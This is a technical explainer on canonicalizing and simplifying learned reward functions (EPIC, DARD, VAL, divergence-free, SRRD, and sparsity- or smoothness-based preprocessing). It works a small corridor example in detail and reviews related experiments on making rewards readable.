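A developer can also choose a convention after training by passing the learned reward through a fixed rule that gives all equivalent rewards the same output. This rule is called a canonicalization, and its output is the reward's canonical form.

Researchers designed most canonicalizations to measure the distance between two rewards. For that purpose, it is enough that shaping the input never changes the output and that rewards for different tasks get different outputs. To plot the output in place of the input, a person also needs the two to be equivalent, or the plot will show a different task. Invariance to shaping does not guarantee this equivalence, since a rule that turns every reward into zero is also invariant.

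Several of the rules below share one idea. From the reward itself, they compute a number F(s) for each state, chosen so that shaping the reward by Φ lowers F(s) by Φ(s). In the sum

R(s, a, s′) + γF(s′) − F(s)

the change in F then cancels the change in R. The sum is also equivalent to R, because the added terms are themselves potential shaping, with F as the potential.

### EPIC averages over all pairs of states

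EPIC, the distance that came out as 0 for the Sparse and Dense heatmaps, is short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. Before comparing two rewards, Gleave and colleagues put each of them through this formula:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The lowercase letters denote the transition being evaluated. The capital letters are random variables. S and S′ are drawn independently from one distribution over states, A is drawn from a distribution over actions, and the formula averages over these draws. The user chooses both distributions, which need not reflect how the environment behaves.

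The formula is easier to follow with two abbreviations. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving s when the action and the next state are both random, and let M be the average of m over all states. Then

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

Now shape the reward by Φ, and write Φ̄ for the average potential. The four parts change as follows:

| Part | Change |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
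| γm(s′) | −γΦ(s′) + γ²Φ̄ |
| −m(s) | Φ(s) − γΦ̄ |
| −γM | γΦ̄ − γ²Φ̄ |

The right-hand column adds up to zero. This depends on S and S′ having the same distribution, so that Φ̄ is the same number for both.

The output is equivalent to the input when γ is below 1. The terms γm(s′) − m(s) are shaping with m as the potential, and the constant −γM is also shaping unless γ is 1.

In the corridor, the reward depends only on the two states, so the actions can be ignored. EPIC needs a reward for all nine pairs of states, including three jumps that are impossible in the corridor. Suppose the original reward is 0 for these jumps, the misleading potential (0, −5, −10) shapes them like any other transition, and all nine pairs have equal weight.

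For the original reward, m is 0, 0.333 and 0 in the three states, and γM is 0.1. The move into the goal therefore gets 1 + 0 − 0.333 − 0.1 = 0.567. For the shaped reward, m is −4.5, 0.833 and 5.5, and γM is 0.55. The same move gets −3 + 4.95 − 0.833 − 0.55, which is again 0.567.

| Transition | Original reward | Shaped reward | EPIC form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1→1 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 1→2 | 0 | −4.5 | 0.2 |
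| 2→1 | 0 | 5 | −0.433 |
| 2→2 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.133 |
| 2→3 | 1 | −3 | 0.567 |
| 3→3 | 0 | 1 | −0.1 |
| 1→3 (impossible) | 0 | −9 | −0.1 |
| 3→1 (impossible) | 0 | 10 | −0.1 |
| 3→2 (impossible) | 0 | 5.5 | 0.2 |

The canonical form is far less misleading than the shaped reward. The move into the goal now has the highest value, and the retreat from state 2 has the lowest. But the formula makes the form unique, not necessarily simple. The original reward had only one non-zero entry, while the canonical form has no zero entries. A reader might conclude that somebody had set a penalty of 0.433 for retreating, when the original reward has no penalties.

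A plot of this form also has to include the loop in state 3, where the agent now loses 0.1 on every step forever. If the episode ended on arrival in state 3, waiting one step in state 2 would lower the return by 0.19 instead of 0.1.

### What happens when the impossible transitions have arbitrary rewards

Gleave and colleagues include impossible transitions because a move that the training environment rules out may be possible where the agent is used. EPIC also needs no knowledge of either environment. Including these transitions makes sense for a hand-written reward, whose values are deliberate everywhere. But a reward network has not been trained on impossible transitions, so its outputs for them can be anything.

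Impossible transitions can far outnumber possible ones. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a 10×10 grid. It has 100 states and so at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time in four directions can make fewer than 400 of them. EPIC would then average almost entirely over moves that the agent can't make.

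Suppose a network matches the original corridor reward everywhere except on the impossible jump from state 3 to state 1, where it outputs −10. The error makes no difference to any agent in the corridor, but it lowers m(3) from 0 to −3.33 and M to −1. The canonical value of the move into the goal becomes 1 − 3 − 0.333 + 0.9 = −1.433, which is now the lowest of the six possible transitions, and the value of the retreat from state 2 becomes 0.567. The result is still equivalent to the original reward within the corridor, where going right still beats waiting by 0.1. But EPIC has replaced one arbitrary potential with another, so a person looking at the plot again sees a goal that looks like something to avoid.

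Gleave and colleagues worked out how far an error on one transition can spread. If the reward for going from x to x′ by action u is off by λ, the shaping that EPIC applies changes by at most

λ(1 + γp(x)) p(u) p(x′)

where p is the probability of drawing each state or action. They recommend broad distributions for this reason, since no single transition then has much weight. Breadth helps against isolated errors. It does less against a network that is wrong on most impossible transitions in the same direction, because those errors don't average out.

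### DARD stays close to the transition, but can change the task

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, compare EPIC's problem to asking a network about a home robot that teleports across the room. Their alternative is the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD. It needs a model of the environment that predicts next states, which a developer can write or learn from data. The formula looks almost the same as EPIC's:

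C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Here S′ is a state that the model predicts after s, and S″ is one that it predicts after s′. Shaping again cancels. The term γR(s′, A, S″) removes the potential of s′ but adds γ²Φ(S″), and −R(s, A, S′) removes the potential of s but adds −γΦ(S′). The term −γR(S′, A, S″) then cancels both added terms.

Wulfe and colleagues isolated the difference between DARD and EPIC by building a reward that equals a shaped version of the ground truth on feasible transitions and is random noise on all others. In a simulation where an agent steers around bouncing balls, the DARD distance between this reward and the ground truth was 0. The EPIC distance was 0.642, the same as the distance between the raw rewards without canonicalization.

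DARD can still use impossible transitions. S″ follows s′ but not necessarily S′, so the move from S′ to S″ may not exist. For the corridor's move from 2 to 3, S′ can be state 1 and S″ is always state 3, so the average includes the impossible jump from 1 to 3. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that such moves are much closer to real ones than EPIC's are.

The same term causes a worse problem for someone who wants to plot the result. Potential shaping is always the sum of a part that depends on s and a part that depends on s′. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that DARD's term −γR(S′, A, S″) depends on both at once, so DARD's output need not be equivalent to its input. They leave open whether the output ranks policies in the same order.

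The corridor shows that DARD's output need not be equivalent to its input. Here the model chooses evenly among the moves available in each state, S′ and S″ are drawn independently, and the reward for impossible jumps stays at 0. DARD then gives 0.367 for the move into the goal, with or without shaping. Applying the formula again to its own output gives 0.425. Equivalent inputs have the same output, so if the first output were equivalent to the input, the second pass would also have given 0.367.

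The difference can change what the agent should do. If we add a reward of 0.08 for each step of staying in state 1, staying there forever is worth 0.8 and walking to the goal is worth 0.9, so an optimal agent walks. In DARD's form, staying earns 0.058 per step, or 0.58 in total. Walking earns 0.098 for the first step and 0.367 for the second, for a total of 0.098 + 0.9 × 0.367 = 0.428, so an optimal agent stays in state 1 forever. A person who plotted this form would be inspecting the wrong task, even if the learned reward were perfect.

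Wulfe and colleagues report a further limitation of DARD. In robotics, the time between steps is often short and the reward smooth, so nearby transitions have almost the same reward. DARD subtracts these rewards from one another, so the result may be mostly noise from the network.

### S′-redistribution: a second kind of invisible change

In *A General Framework for Reward Function Distances*, Jenner, Skalse and Gleave (2022) call EPIC and DARD ad hoc and object that they cover only some of the relevant changes to a reward. Neither formula removes a change that arises when an action has several possible outcomes.

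Suppose that going right from state 2 fails half the time and leaves the agent where it was. A reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for failing then has an expected value of 0.5, and so does a reward of −9 for reaching the goal and 10 for failing. The agent can choose the action but not the outcome, so in this environment the same behaviour is best under both rewards. A heatmap that shows each outcome separately would still make them look like opposites.

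Skalse and colleagues, in their 2022 work on what training data leave undetermined, named this S′-redistribution. It moves reward among the possible next states of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. In symbols, for every s and a,

E[R₁(s, a, S′)] = E[R₂(s, a, S′)]

where S′ follows the environment's dynamics. Impossible next states have zero probability, so the definition also lets their rewards change freely. The −10 on the corridor's impossible jump is an example.

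Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that, in a single known environment, two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by some combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling.

### VAL subtracts the value of a fixed policy

The STARC paper requires a canonicalization to remove both shaping and S′-redistribution, and to change nothing else about the reward. The simplest formula that Skalse and colleagues offer is value-adjusted levelling, or VAL:

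C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) − V(s)]

V is the value function of a fixed policy under the input reward. Shaping lowers V(s) by exactly Φ(s), so the potential cancels with no constant left over. The formula averages over only the next states S′ that the action can lead to, so impossible transitions don't affect the output. Averaging also removes the redistribution, and the output no longer depends on which next state occurred.

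The expected value of the reward plus γV(S′) is the action's Q-value, so VAL's output is Q(s, a) − V(s), the action's advantage over the fixed policy. This is how much the expected return changes if the agent takes the action once and then follows the policy, instead of following the policy from the start.

For a policy that chooses evenly among the available moves in the corridor, the values of the three states are 0.6, 0.733 and 0. VAL gives 1 − 0.733 = 0.267 for entering the goal, −0.073 for waiting in state 2 and −0.193 for retreating. These three numbers add up to zero because the advantages in each state average to zero under the policy that defines them. VAL therefore imposes the same kind of condition as GenPQR.

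The fixed policy greatly affects what a reader sees. If it never moves, every state has a value of 0 under the original reward, so VAL returns that reward unchanged, with its single 1 at the goal. VAL returns the same result for the shaped reward. If the policy always goes right, VAL returns the optimal advantage, in which the goal does not stand out. Skalse (2025) stresses, in a summary post also titled *STARC*, that the policy must be the same for every reward. A person comparing two heatmaps should therefore choose one policy before looking at either.

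Skalse and colleagues note that a developer could compute V in an artificial environment designed to make the calculation easy, instead of in the real one. This is enough to remove potential shaping. To remove S′-redistribution as well, the developer would first have to average the rewards over the real next states, because redistribution preserves expected rewards only under the real dynamics.

EPIC is a case of this. If every step sent the agent to a random state, whatever it did, the value of a state s would be m(s) + γM/(1 − γ), which is 1, 1.333 and 1 for the original corridor reward. Adding γV(s′) − V(s) to the reward with these values gives 1 + 0.9 − 1.333 = 0.567 for the goal and also reproduces the rest of the EPIC column. EPIC's numbers therefore show how much better than expected a transition is for an agent that will keep jumping at random, which few readers of a heatmap would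 guess.

The main objection to VAL is the amount of computation it needs. Nyanhongo and colleagues argue that computing a value function takes repeated passes over the environment and can be as much work as training an agent, which direct comparison of rewards was meant to avoid. Skalse's post describes VAL as easy to estimate even in large environments. The policy stays fixed while a network learns its values, so this is at least easier than finding an optimal policy. But the estimates may still not be accurate enough, because the network's errors in V carry over into the canonical form.

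Skalse and colleagues tested the formulas without that complication, in random environments of 32 states and 4 actions where they could compute everything exactly. For 49,152 pairs of random rewards, they measured how well each distance tracks the return an agent loses by optimising one reward instead of the other. The correlation was 0.856 for VAL, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. A version of VAL that skips the averaging over next states did about as well, but only when the comparison weighted transitions by their probability. This weighting gives impossible transitions no influence, so part of VAL's lead may come from ignoring them. The test did not use learned rewards or have people read the rewards.

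Because VAL depends on the environment's dynamics, it can also hide differences between rewards that matter when those dynamics change. If the agent moves to an environment where going right always works, the reward of −9 for reaching the goal and 10 for failing gives that action an immediate reward of −9, while the original reward would give 1. VAL computed with the old dynamics gives the same output for both rewards, so the reader gets no warning. In an extreme version described by Skalse and colleagues in 2022, redistribution alone can give any expected reward to every action whose outcome probabilities change. Anyone inspecting a reward with VAL should therefore use the dynamics of the environment where the agent will act.

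### The divergence-free form has the smallest squared size

Jenner and colleagues, in their work on potential shaping as a kind of calculus, don't start from an average. They search all the rewards equivalent to R for the smallest one, measured by its squares. In other words, they choose the potential Ψ that minimises

Σ w(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s)]²

The user chooses the positive weights w, and the sum covers only transitions that the user considers possible. The method needs no probabilities, and it always returns an equivalent reward because it only considers equivalent rewards as candidates.

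Setting the derivative with respect to each Ψ(s) to zero gives a condition on the resulting reward R*. In every state,

sum of wR* over the transitions out of s = γ × (sum of wR* over the transitions into s)

In vector calculus, the divergence at a point measures how much more flows out of it than in. Jenner and colleagues define a discounted version for rewards, and R* is the one equivalent reward whose divergence is zero everywhere. Finding R* means solving a linear system with one equation per state, where the unknowns are the potential's values at each state. The system has a single solution if γ is below 1 and every state lies on some loop, but R* is unique even without these conditions.

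With equal weights on the corridor's six possible transitions, the solution is Ψ = (0.232, 0.235, −0.840). The reward for entering the goal falls from 1 to 0.009. The largest reward is 0.084, for staying in state 3, and the four transitions among states 1 and 2 have rewards between −0.026 and −0.021. The condition for state 3 holds, since 0.084 is 0.9 times the sum of 0.084 and 0.009.

The form looks so different because squaring penalizes one large reward heavily. The original reward has a squared size of 1, and spreading it over all the future steps in state 3 reduces this to 0.009. In effect, the agent is now rewarded for being in state 3 instead of for a single move. A reader can still see what the task is, perhaps more easily than in the EPIC form, but would not guess that the designers wrote a reward for a single move. A measure of size that penalized a few large rewards less would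 give a different member of the class.

This form handles errors better than EPIC. Jenner and colleagues proved that two canonical forms are never farther apart than the rewards they came from, when both distances are measured with the same weighted squares, so a small error in the network stays small overall. The network's −10 for the jump from state 3 to state 1 has no effect because that jump isn't on the list.

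Skalse and colleagues define a version that also removes S′-redistribution, again by choosing the equivalent reward with the smallest squared size. In the 2025 post, Skalse writes that this version is easy to use in proofs but harder than VAL to compute in experiments.

### SRRD works from recorded transitions

The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, or SRRD, is for someone who has a batch of recorded transitions and perhaps no reward values outside it. Nyanhongo and colleagues start from DARD. They replace the term −γR(S′, A, S″) with an average over the whole batch, −γR(S₃, A, S₄), where S₃ is a recorded starting state and S₄ is a state that follows it. Write S₁ for a state that follows s′ and S₂ for one that follows s. Shaping no longer cancels completely, and what remains is

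E[γ²Φ(S₁) − γΦ(S₂) + γΦ(S₃) − γ²Φ(S₄)]

The reward for leaving a state contains minus the potential of that state. Nyanhongo and colleagues therefore add a suitably discounted reward for leaving each of the four states, which removes all four potentials but brings in those of the states that the agent enters next. To make these cancel in pairs, S₁ and S₄ both lead to S₅, a state that follows S₁, while S₂ and S₃ both lead to S₆, a state that follows S₂. The complete formula is

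C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

Only the moves from S₃ to S₆ and from S₄ to S₅ may be impossible. The batch probably still contains some of these moves, because the recorded starting states S₃ include the states in S₂, and the recorded next states S₄ include those in S₁.

Nyanhongo and colleagues prove that shaping never changes the output. They don't prove that the output is equivalent to the input, and in general it isn't. Sorting the terms shows why. The ones that depend on s add up to −F(s), where

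F(s) = E[R(s, A, S₂) + γR(S₂, A, S₆) − γR(S₃, A, S₆)]

The added terms that depend on s′ sum to γ times the same expression, except that S₄ replaces S₃. If S₃ and S₄ have the same distribution, the added terms are potential shaping plus a constant, and the output is equivalent to the input when γ is below 1. Long recordings nearly meet this condition because each next state is also the starting state of the following transition, but short recordings may not. Another possible mismatch is that the definition excludes terminal states from S₂ but includes them in S₁.

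In the corridor, suppose the recorded starting states are evenly spread, the agent moves at random and state 3 counts as an ordinary state. State 3 then makes up 44% of the next states but only a third of the starting states. As a result, going right from state 2 beats waiting by 0.125 in the SRRD form instead of the correct 0.1, though the best policy stays the same in this example.

The function F also shows what SRRD's numbers mean. Its first two terms are the expected reward over the next two steps from s, so SRRD is roughly VAL with a value function that stops after two steps, plus a correction for where those steps lead.

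### Choosing a form to look at

The next table shows the results of applying the five formulas to the same corridor task, using the random policy for VAL and equal weights for the divergence-free form.

| Transition | Original | EPIC | DARD | VAL | Divergence-free | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1→1 | 0 | −0.100 | 0 | −0.060 | −0.023 | −0.103 |
| 1→2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.060 | −0.021 | 0.090 |
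| 2→1 | 0 | −0.433 | −0.333 | −0.193 | −0.026 | −0.303 |
| 2→2 | 0 | −0.133 | −0.133 | −0.073 | −0.023 | −0.110 |
| 2→3 | 1 | 0.567 | 0.367 | 0.267 | 0.009 | 0.375 |
| 3→3 | 0 | −0.100 | 0 | 0 | 0.084 | −0.025 |

Retreating now has the lowest number in every column, so all five formulas remove the false impression that the agent should retreat. None of them restores the original column, and no formula could do so reliably, because the original and shaped rewards have the same canonical form. Readers therefore can't tell from the output which reward the designers intended.

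VAL and the divergence-free form are the safest choices for rewards that people will read, because both keep the task intact and ignore rewards for impossible transitions. VAL suits someone who can simulate the environment and wants to know which actions the reward favours there. The divergence-free form requires knowing only which transitions are possible, and it remains valid if their probabilities change. EPIC is reasonable when the reward is meaningful for every pair of states, as in a small environment with a hand-written reward. DARD and SRRD may still be useful as distances, but a heatmap of either can show a different task from the one the learned reward defines.

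| Form | Knowledge of the dynamics | Use of impossible transitions | Is the output equivalent to the input? | What a number means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | None | Heavy, in all the averages | Yes, if γ is below 1 | How much better than expected the transition is for an agent that then jumps at random |
| DARD | A model that predicts next states | Some, close to the transition | Not in general, and the best policy can change | How the reward compares with rewards nearby |
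| VAL | A model, or the ability to sample next states | None | Yes in the environment used, apart from S′-redistribution | The advantage of the action over a fixed policy |
| Divergence-free | A list of possible transitions | None | Yes | The transition's share of the reward, once spread to make the squares as small as possible |
| SRRD | A batch of recorded transitions | Some, in two of the averages | Only if starting states and next states have the same distribution, and γ is below 1 | Roughly, the advantage over the recorded behaviour, looking two steps ahead |

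## Searching for the simplest equivalent reward

Like the divergence-free form, Jenner and Gleave's method comes from a search over equivalent rewards, but the search minimises a proxy for how hard a reward is to read instead of minimising squares. They call this preprocessing because it happens before anyone plots the reward.

### A class of rewards and a cost

The method's user must choose which rewards count as equivalent and which cost function to minimise. Jenner and Gleave allow only potential shaping, which keeps rewards equivalent whatever the dynamics. They leave out positive scaling because their plots can show rewards of any size. The output therefore stays in the same units as the input. They note that if the reward will be used in only one known environment, the method could also allow S′-redistribution, which would give the search more rewards to choose from.

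Given a learned reward r and a cost function J, the method outputs the shaped version r′ of r that minimizes J(r′) over all potentials Φ.

In a small gridworld, Φ is a table with one number per state. In a larger environment, it is a small neural network that maps each state to a number. Each round of the search draws a batch of transitions, looks up their learned rewards, adds the shaping term to each and computes the loss. Gradient descent then changes Φ slightly to lower the loss.

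In the corridor with the misleading potential, the six rewards are 0, −4.5, 5, 0.5, −3 and 1. If gradient descent minimizes the sum of their absolute values, that sum starts at 14. Raising Φ(2) by a small amount ε changes four of the rewards. It moves the −4.5 for entering state 2 closer to zero by 0.9ε, the 5 for retreating by ε and the 0.5 for waiting by 0.1ε, but it moves the −3 for entering the goal away from zero by ε. The sum falls by ε overall, so gradient descent raises Φ(2).

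This calculation uses the learned reward's values but not its derivative, so the developer can treat the reward as a black box, regardless of which network computes it or what feedback it was trained on. The search only adds potential shaping, so its output is always equivalent to the input. If the search stops early or gets stuck, the plot is hard to read, but the reward still defines the same task.

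*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) lists preprocessing among several ways to make rewards interpretable, but notes that interpretable representations can hurt performance. This concern applies when a developer restricts the reward to a simple form, such as a decision tree, and then trains an agent on it. With preprocessing, the developer can train on the original reward and use the simplified one only for inspection.

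The idea has not spread much. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), mentions no other method that rewrites an existing reward into an equivalent, more readable one.

### Sparse rewards and smooth rewards

A reward that is zero almost everywhere is easy to read, because only a few transitions need attention. The obvious cost would be the number of non-zero rewards. But this count jumps from one whole number to another, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. A learned reward also contains noise, and there is usually no potential that brings most of its values to exactly zero. Jenner and Gleave therefore use a softer cost:

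J_sparse(r) = E[f(r(s, a, s′))], where f(x) is either |x| or log(1 + |x|)

The expectation is over the coverage distribution. In gridworlds, this distribution weights every possible transition equally, and in larger environments it is the distribution of the plotted transitions.

The absolute version adds the same penalty for each unit of reward, wherever it falls. The logarithmic version adds less when the reward is already large. Raising a reward from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.095 to the penalty, while raising one from 5 to 5.1 adds only 0.017. The logarithmic version therefore gives a few large rewards a lower penalty than many small ones with the same total, which makes it closer to a count of nonzero rewards.

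The other cost measures how much the reward changes from one step to the next:

J_smooth(r) = E[f(r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) − r(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₂))]

with the same two choices of f. A low value means that the reward drifts slowly along a trajectory, so a reader can follow the trend without studying each transition.

Jenner and Gleave don't expect any one formula to capture readability. Each of their costs describes a property that is sufficient but not necessary for a reward to be readable. For instance, a reward that takes one value in the left half of a map and another in the right half is easy to understand, though it may have no zeros. They therefore suggest minimising several costs and showing the user all the results, with the lowest-cost result first if the costs are on comparable scales.

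The right cost function also depends on how the reward is displayed. For a saliency map, which marks the parts of the input that affect the reward, a reward that depends on few features might be best, even if its values are rarely zero. Jenner and Gleave regard their two cost functions as simple first attempts that are "likely far from optimal".

### The sparsest rewards in the corridor

The corridor is small enough to solve exactly. The search starts from the original reward, whose only nonzero value is 1, and again uses the sum of absolute values over the six possible transitions.

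If the agent stays in state 3 forever, the best potential is Φ = (0, 0, −1.11). It lowers the reward for entering the goal by 0.9 × 1.11 = 1, to zero, and raises the reward for staying there by 0.1 × 1.11 = 0.11. No other reward changes, so the objective falls from 1 to 0.11. The agent is now rewarded for staying at the goal instead of for entering it. With discounting, a reward of 0.11 per step forever is worth 1.11 on arrival and 1 one step earlier, the same as the original reward for entering.

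A search that starts from the misleading version ends at the same reward, with Φ = (0, 5, 8.89), and reduces the cost from 14 to 0.11. Minimizing the absolute smoothness cost also gives this reward if all pairs of consecutive transitions have equal weight.

If the episode ends on arrival in state 3, the reward for arriving cannot be moved to a later step. The potential of state 3 must then be zero, a condition that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* credits to Grześ (2017). Without this condition, the search could set Φ(3) to −1.11, which would make every reward in the corridor zero. The cost would then be 0, but the rewards would no longer define a task.

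With Φ(3) held at zero, the cost is lowest at Φ = (0.9, 1, 0), the best possible return from each state. The resulting reward is the optimal advantage, with a cost of 0.38. Raising Φ(2) from zero to x and Φ(1) from zero to 0.9x reduces the reward for entering the goal by x, but makes the rewards for the three mistakes negative by a total of only 0.38x. The cost therefore falls until the reward for entering the goal reaches zero at x = 1.

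Smoothness gives a different answer when the episode ends. With Φ = (1.11, 1.11, 0), the reward is −0.11 on every step, so the smoothness cost is 0.

| Transition | Original | Sparsest, agent stays in state 3 | Sparsest, episode ends in state 3 | Smoothest, episode ends in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1→1 | 0 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| 1→2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.11 |
| 2→1 | 0 | 0 | −0.19 | −0.11 |
| 2→2 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
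| 2→3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.11 |
| 3→3 | 0 | 0.11 | – | – |
| Sum of absolute values | 1 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

Each column is a fair description of the task. The original rewards the agent for reaching state 3, and the next column rewards it for being there. The optimal advantage penalizes waiting or turning back. In the last column, every step has a reward of −0.11 until the episode ends, so the agent should finish quickly. This is perhaps the simplest description, but its heatmap would be a single colour, which is useless to anyone who doesn't know where the episode ends. Showing several outputs helps here, because the sparse version at least marks the wrong turns.

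None of the searches returns the designer's original reward. In the episode that ends, the search that minimizes the absolute cost even replaces a reward that has a single non-zero entry of 1 with one that has three small negative entries, because their absolute values add up to less than 1.

### Units and weights change the answer

Multiplying every reward by the same number can change which reward is best under the logarithmic cost, but not under the absolute cost. In the corridor where the episode ends, with a reward of 1, the logarithmic cost summed over the transitions is 0.36 for the optimal advantage and 0.69 for the original reward. With a reward of 20, the costs are 3.7 and 3.0, so the original reward has the lower cost. Two developers who express the same reward in different units could therefore get different pictures.

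The logarithmic cost can also trap the search in a local minimum. With a payment of 2, the optimal advantage has a lower cost than the original reward (0.67 against 1.10), but gradient descent starting from the original reward never reaches it because any small change to the potential raises the cost. The absolute cost avoids this problem when Φ is a table, because it is then a convex function of the potential.

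The weights matter under both versions. Suppose the agent stays in state 3 forever, and the coverage distribution gives that transition more weight than the others. The reward of 0.11 per step then adds more to the cost. Once the transition has more than 3.42 times the weight of each other transition, the optimal advantage has the lowest absolute cost. Recordings of agents that reach the goal and wait there could easily give staying in state 3 that much weight.

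At exactly 3.42, the two rewards and every mixture of them tie. A search can then return any of these, so two equivalent inputs may end up with different plots. Preprocessing with the absolute cost is therefore not always a canonicalization in the strict sense. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a weighted sum of squares has exactly one minimum. Using squares therefore avoids this problem, but it causes the smearing seen in the divergence-free form.

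### Tests where the researchers added the shaping

Jenner and Gleave tested the search by adding their own shaping to simple rewards and then trying to recover the originals. Most of these tests used a 10×10 gridworld.

The experiments used two rewards, Goal and Path. Goal is 1 on a single square in the top right corner and 0 everywhere else. Path favours one diagonal route to the goal, so many of its values are not zero. The experiments tested each reward unshaped and with three potentials: the Manhattan distance to the goal (the number of horizontal and vertical steps needed to get there), the same distance with its sign reversed, and a random number for each square. One sign of the distance rewards the agent for every step towards the goal, and the other penalises those steps, like the misleading potential in the corridor. The random potential made the most confusing heatmaps. Processing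 all eight rewards with each of the four versions of the costs gave 32 heatmaps.

The search returned all the shaped versions of Goal to something close to the single bright square and left the unshaped version nearly unchanged. It moved the reward in the corridor but not in Goal because the corridor rewards one move, while Goal gives the agent 1 on every step it spends on the square. Moving that reward elsewhere would not make the reward function simpler. Removing it from the square would take a potential many times larger, which would change the rewards for entering and leaving the square by much more than it removed.

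Path is the harder test because it has many non-zero values, which makes a sparsity cost a poor match for it. The search still recovered the diagonal pattern from all three shaped versions. Path has a fairly high absolute sparsity cost, but the shaped rewards have even higher costs, so minimising the cost still leads back towards Path. The logarithmic sparsity cost gave a slightly less symmetric picture than the absolute one, but otherwise the choice between them made little difference in the gridworlds.

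The remaining tests used mountain car, a standard control problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. Position and velocity are continuous, so no plot can show every transition. Jenner and Gleave instead plotted the reward over time during five episodes driven by an expert policy. They added two linear potentials, which rise or fall in proportion to the state variables, and a third, more complex one.

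With the logarithmic costs, the search removed both linear potentials exactly, except for a constant added to every reward, which is harmless in this setting. A smoothness cost can't determine this constant because adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the differences between steps. A sparsity cost does determine it, but the absolute version, for example, sets the median reward to zero, regardless of where the designer put zero. The complex potential was harder to remove. The logarithmic costs made the reward much simpler without fully restoring it, and the absolute costs appeared to do worse. The absolute sparsity cost was slightly better in the gridworlds and the logarithmic one was better in mountain car, which is another reason to try both.

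### What a recovered picture proves

Jenner and Gleave judged success by looking at the plots. They did not report a number for how close an output came to the original reward, and no other readers evaluated the plots. The versions of the gridworld heatmaps in Gleave's doctoral dissertation, *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022), use colour scales from −1 to 1, which make a reward of 0.03 that should have been zero practically invisible.

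A measure such as EPIC could not have shown whether the search worked. Every output is equivalent to its input, so the EPIC distance between them is always 0, even when the search has failed and the heatmap is still hard to read. A useful score would have to compare the raw values, for example by averaging the absolute difference between the output and the unshaped original over all transitions. Comparing the final cost with that of the original would also show whether the search had stopped short.

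The gridworld pictures are still good evidence that the optimisation works. The random potential was unrelated to the task, and the search removed it without any information about the original reward. The tests also serve as a control. If the method reliably removes shaping from a clean reward, then clutter that remains in a learned reward is probably part of that reward. Jenner and Gleave use this argument when they turn to learned rewards.

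However, the tests were favourable because the researchers started each one from a simple reward, so they knew that a simple equivalent existed. The results show that the search can find such a reward, but they can't show how often a learned reward has one.

Mountain car was also favourable because, in some of its experiments, Jenner and Gleave could use a linear potential and still find a simple reward. A linear potential can undo linear shaping perfectly but can do little else. A more flexible potential can produce a reward with a lower sparsity cost than the original. In the corridor example, the optimal advantage gives a reward of zero to every move that a perfect agent makes. Whenever the environment and the expert are both deterministic, using the expert's own value function as the potential likewise sets the reward to zero on every transition in the expert's recordings, whatever the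 task. If the search uses only those recordings, a reward that is zero throughout them has the lowest possible sparsity cost.

The small networks that Jenner and Gleave used for harder cases probably gave some protection, since they may not be able to represent the value function closely. Including transitions from worse policies in the search would be safer, even when the plot shows only the expert. Any reward removed from the expert's moves would then show up in the rewards for mistakes, so the search would penalize shaping that flattens the expert's line.

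### Using simplicity to choose a reward during training

Other researchers apply the same preference for simple rewards earlier, while fitting a reward to demonstrations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025), for example, penalizes the sum of absolute reward values when choosing among the rewards that make the demonstrated policy optimal. Its only justification for this is the common belief that rewards should be sparse.

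Some evidence suggests that assuming the true reward is simple helps recover it when the assumption is correct. In one experiment, *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares reward classes that limit the reward's size in different ways. Limiting the sum of absolute values led to rewards much closer to the expert's true one, which the paper attributes to sparsity.

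Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that change over time, such as those of an animal that explores, gets thirsty and then heads for water. They start with all the rewards that explain an entropy-regularised demonstrator, where the free choice is again one number per state, now at each time step. From these they pick the reward that switches least often. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the episode, extending each interval for as long as one unchanging reward can explain the behaviour, then starting a new one. They prove that this greedy procedure finds the smallest possible number of switches in polynomial time.

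The experiment used a 5×5 gridworld with 50-step episodes and five switches at random times, and was repeated with ten different rewards. The algorithm found all five switches every time, both when given the demonstrator's exact policy and when it had to estimate the policy from 8 million trajectories. It found an average of 3.5 switches with 1 million trajectories and only 1.1 with 200,000.

The switches are missing because of how the algorithm handles noise. To allow for errors in the estimated policy, Shehab and colleagues let the reward deviate from an exact fit within a margin that widens as data become scarce. When the margin is wide, a reward that hardly ever changes can fit within it. Preprocessing, by contrast, changes the learned reward only by potential shaping, so it can't erase real structure, but it also can't remove noise unless the noise has the form of potential shaping.

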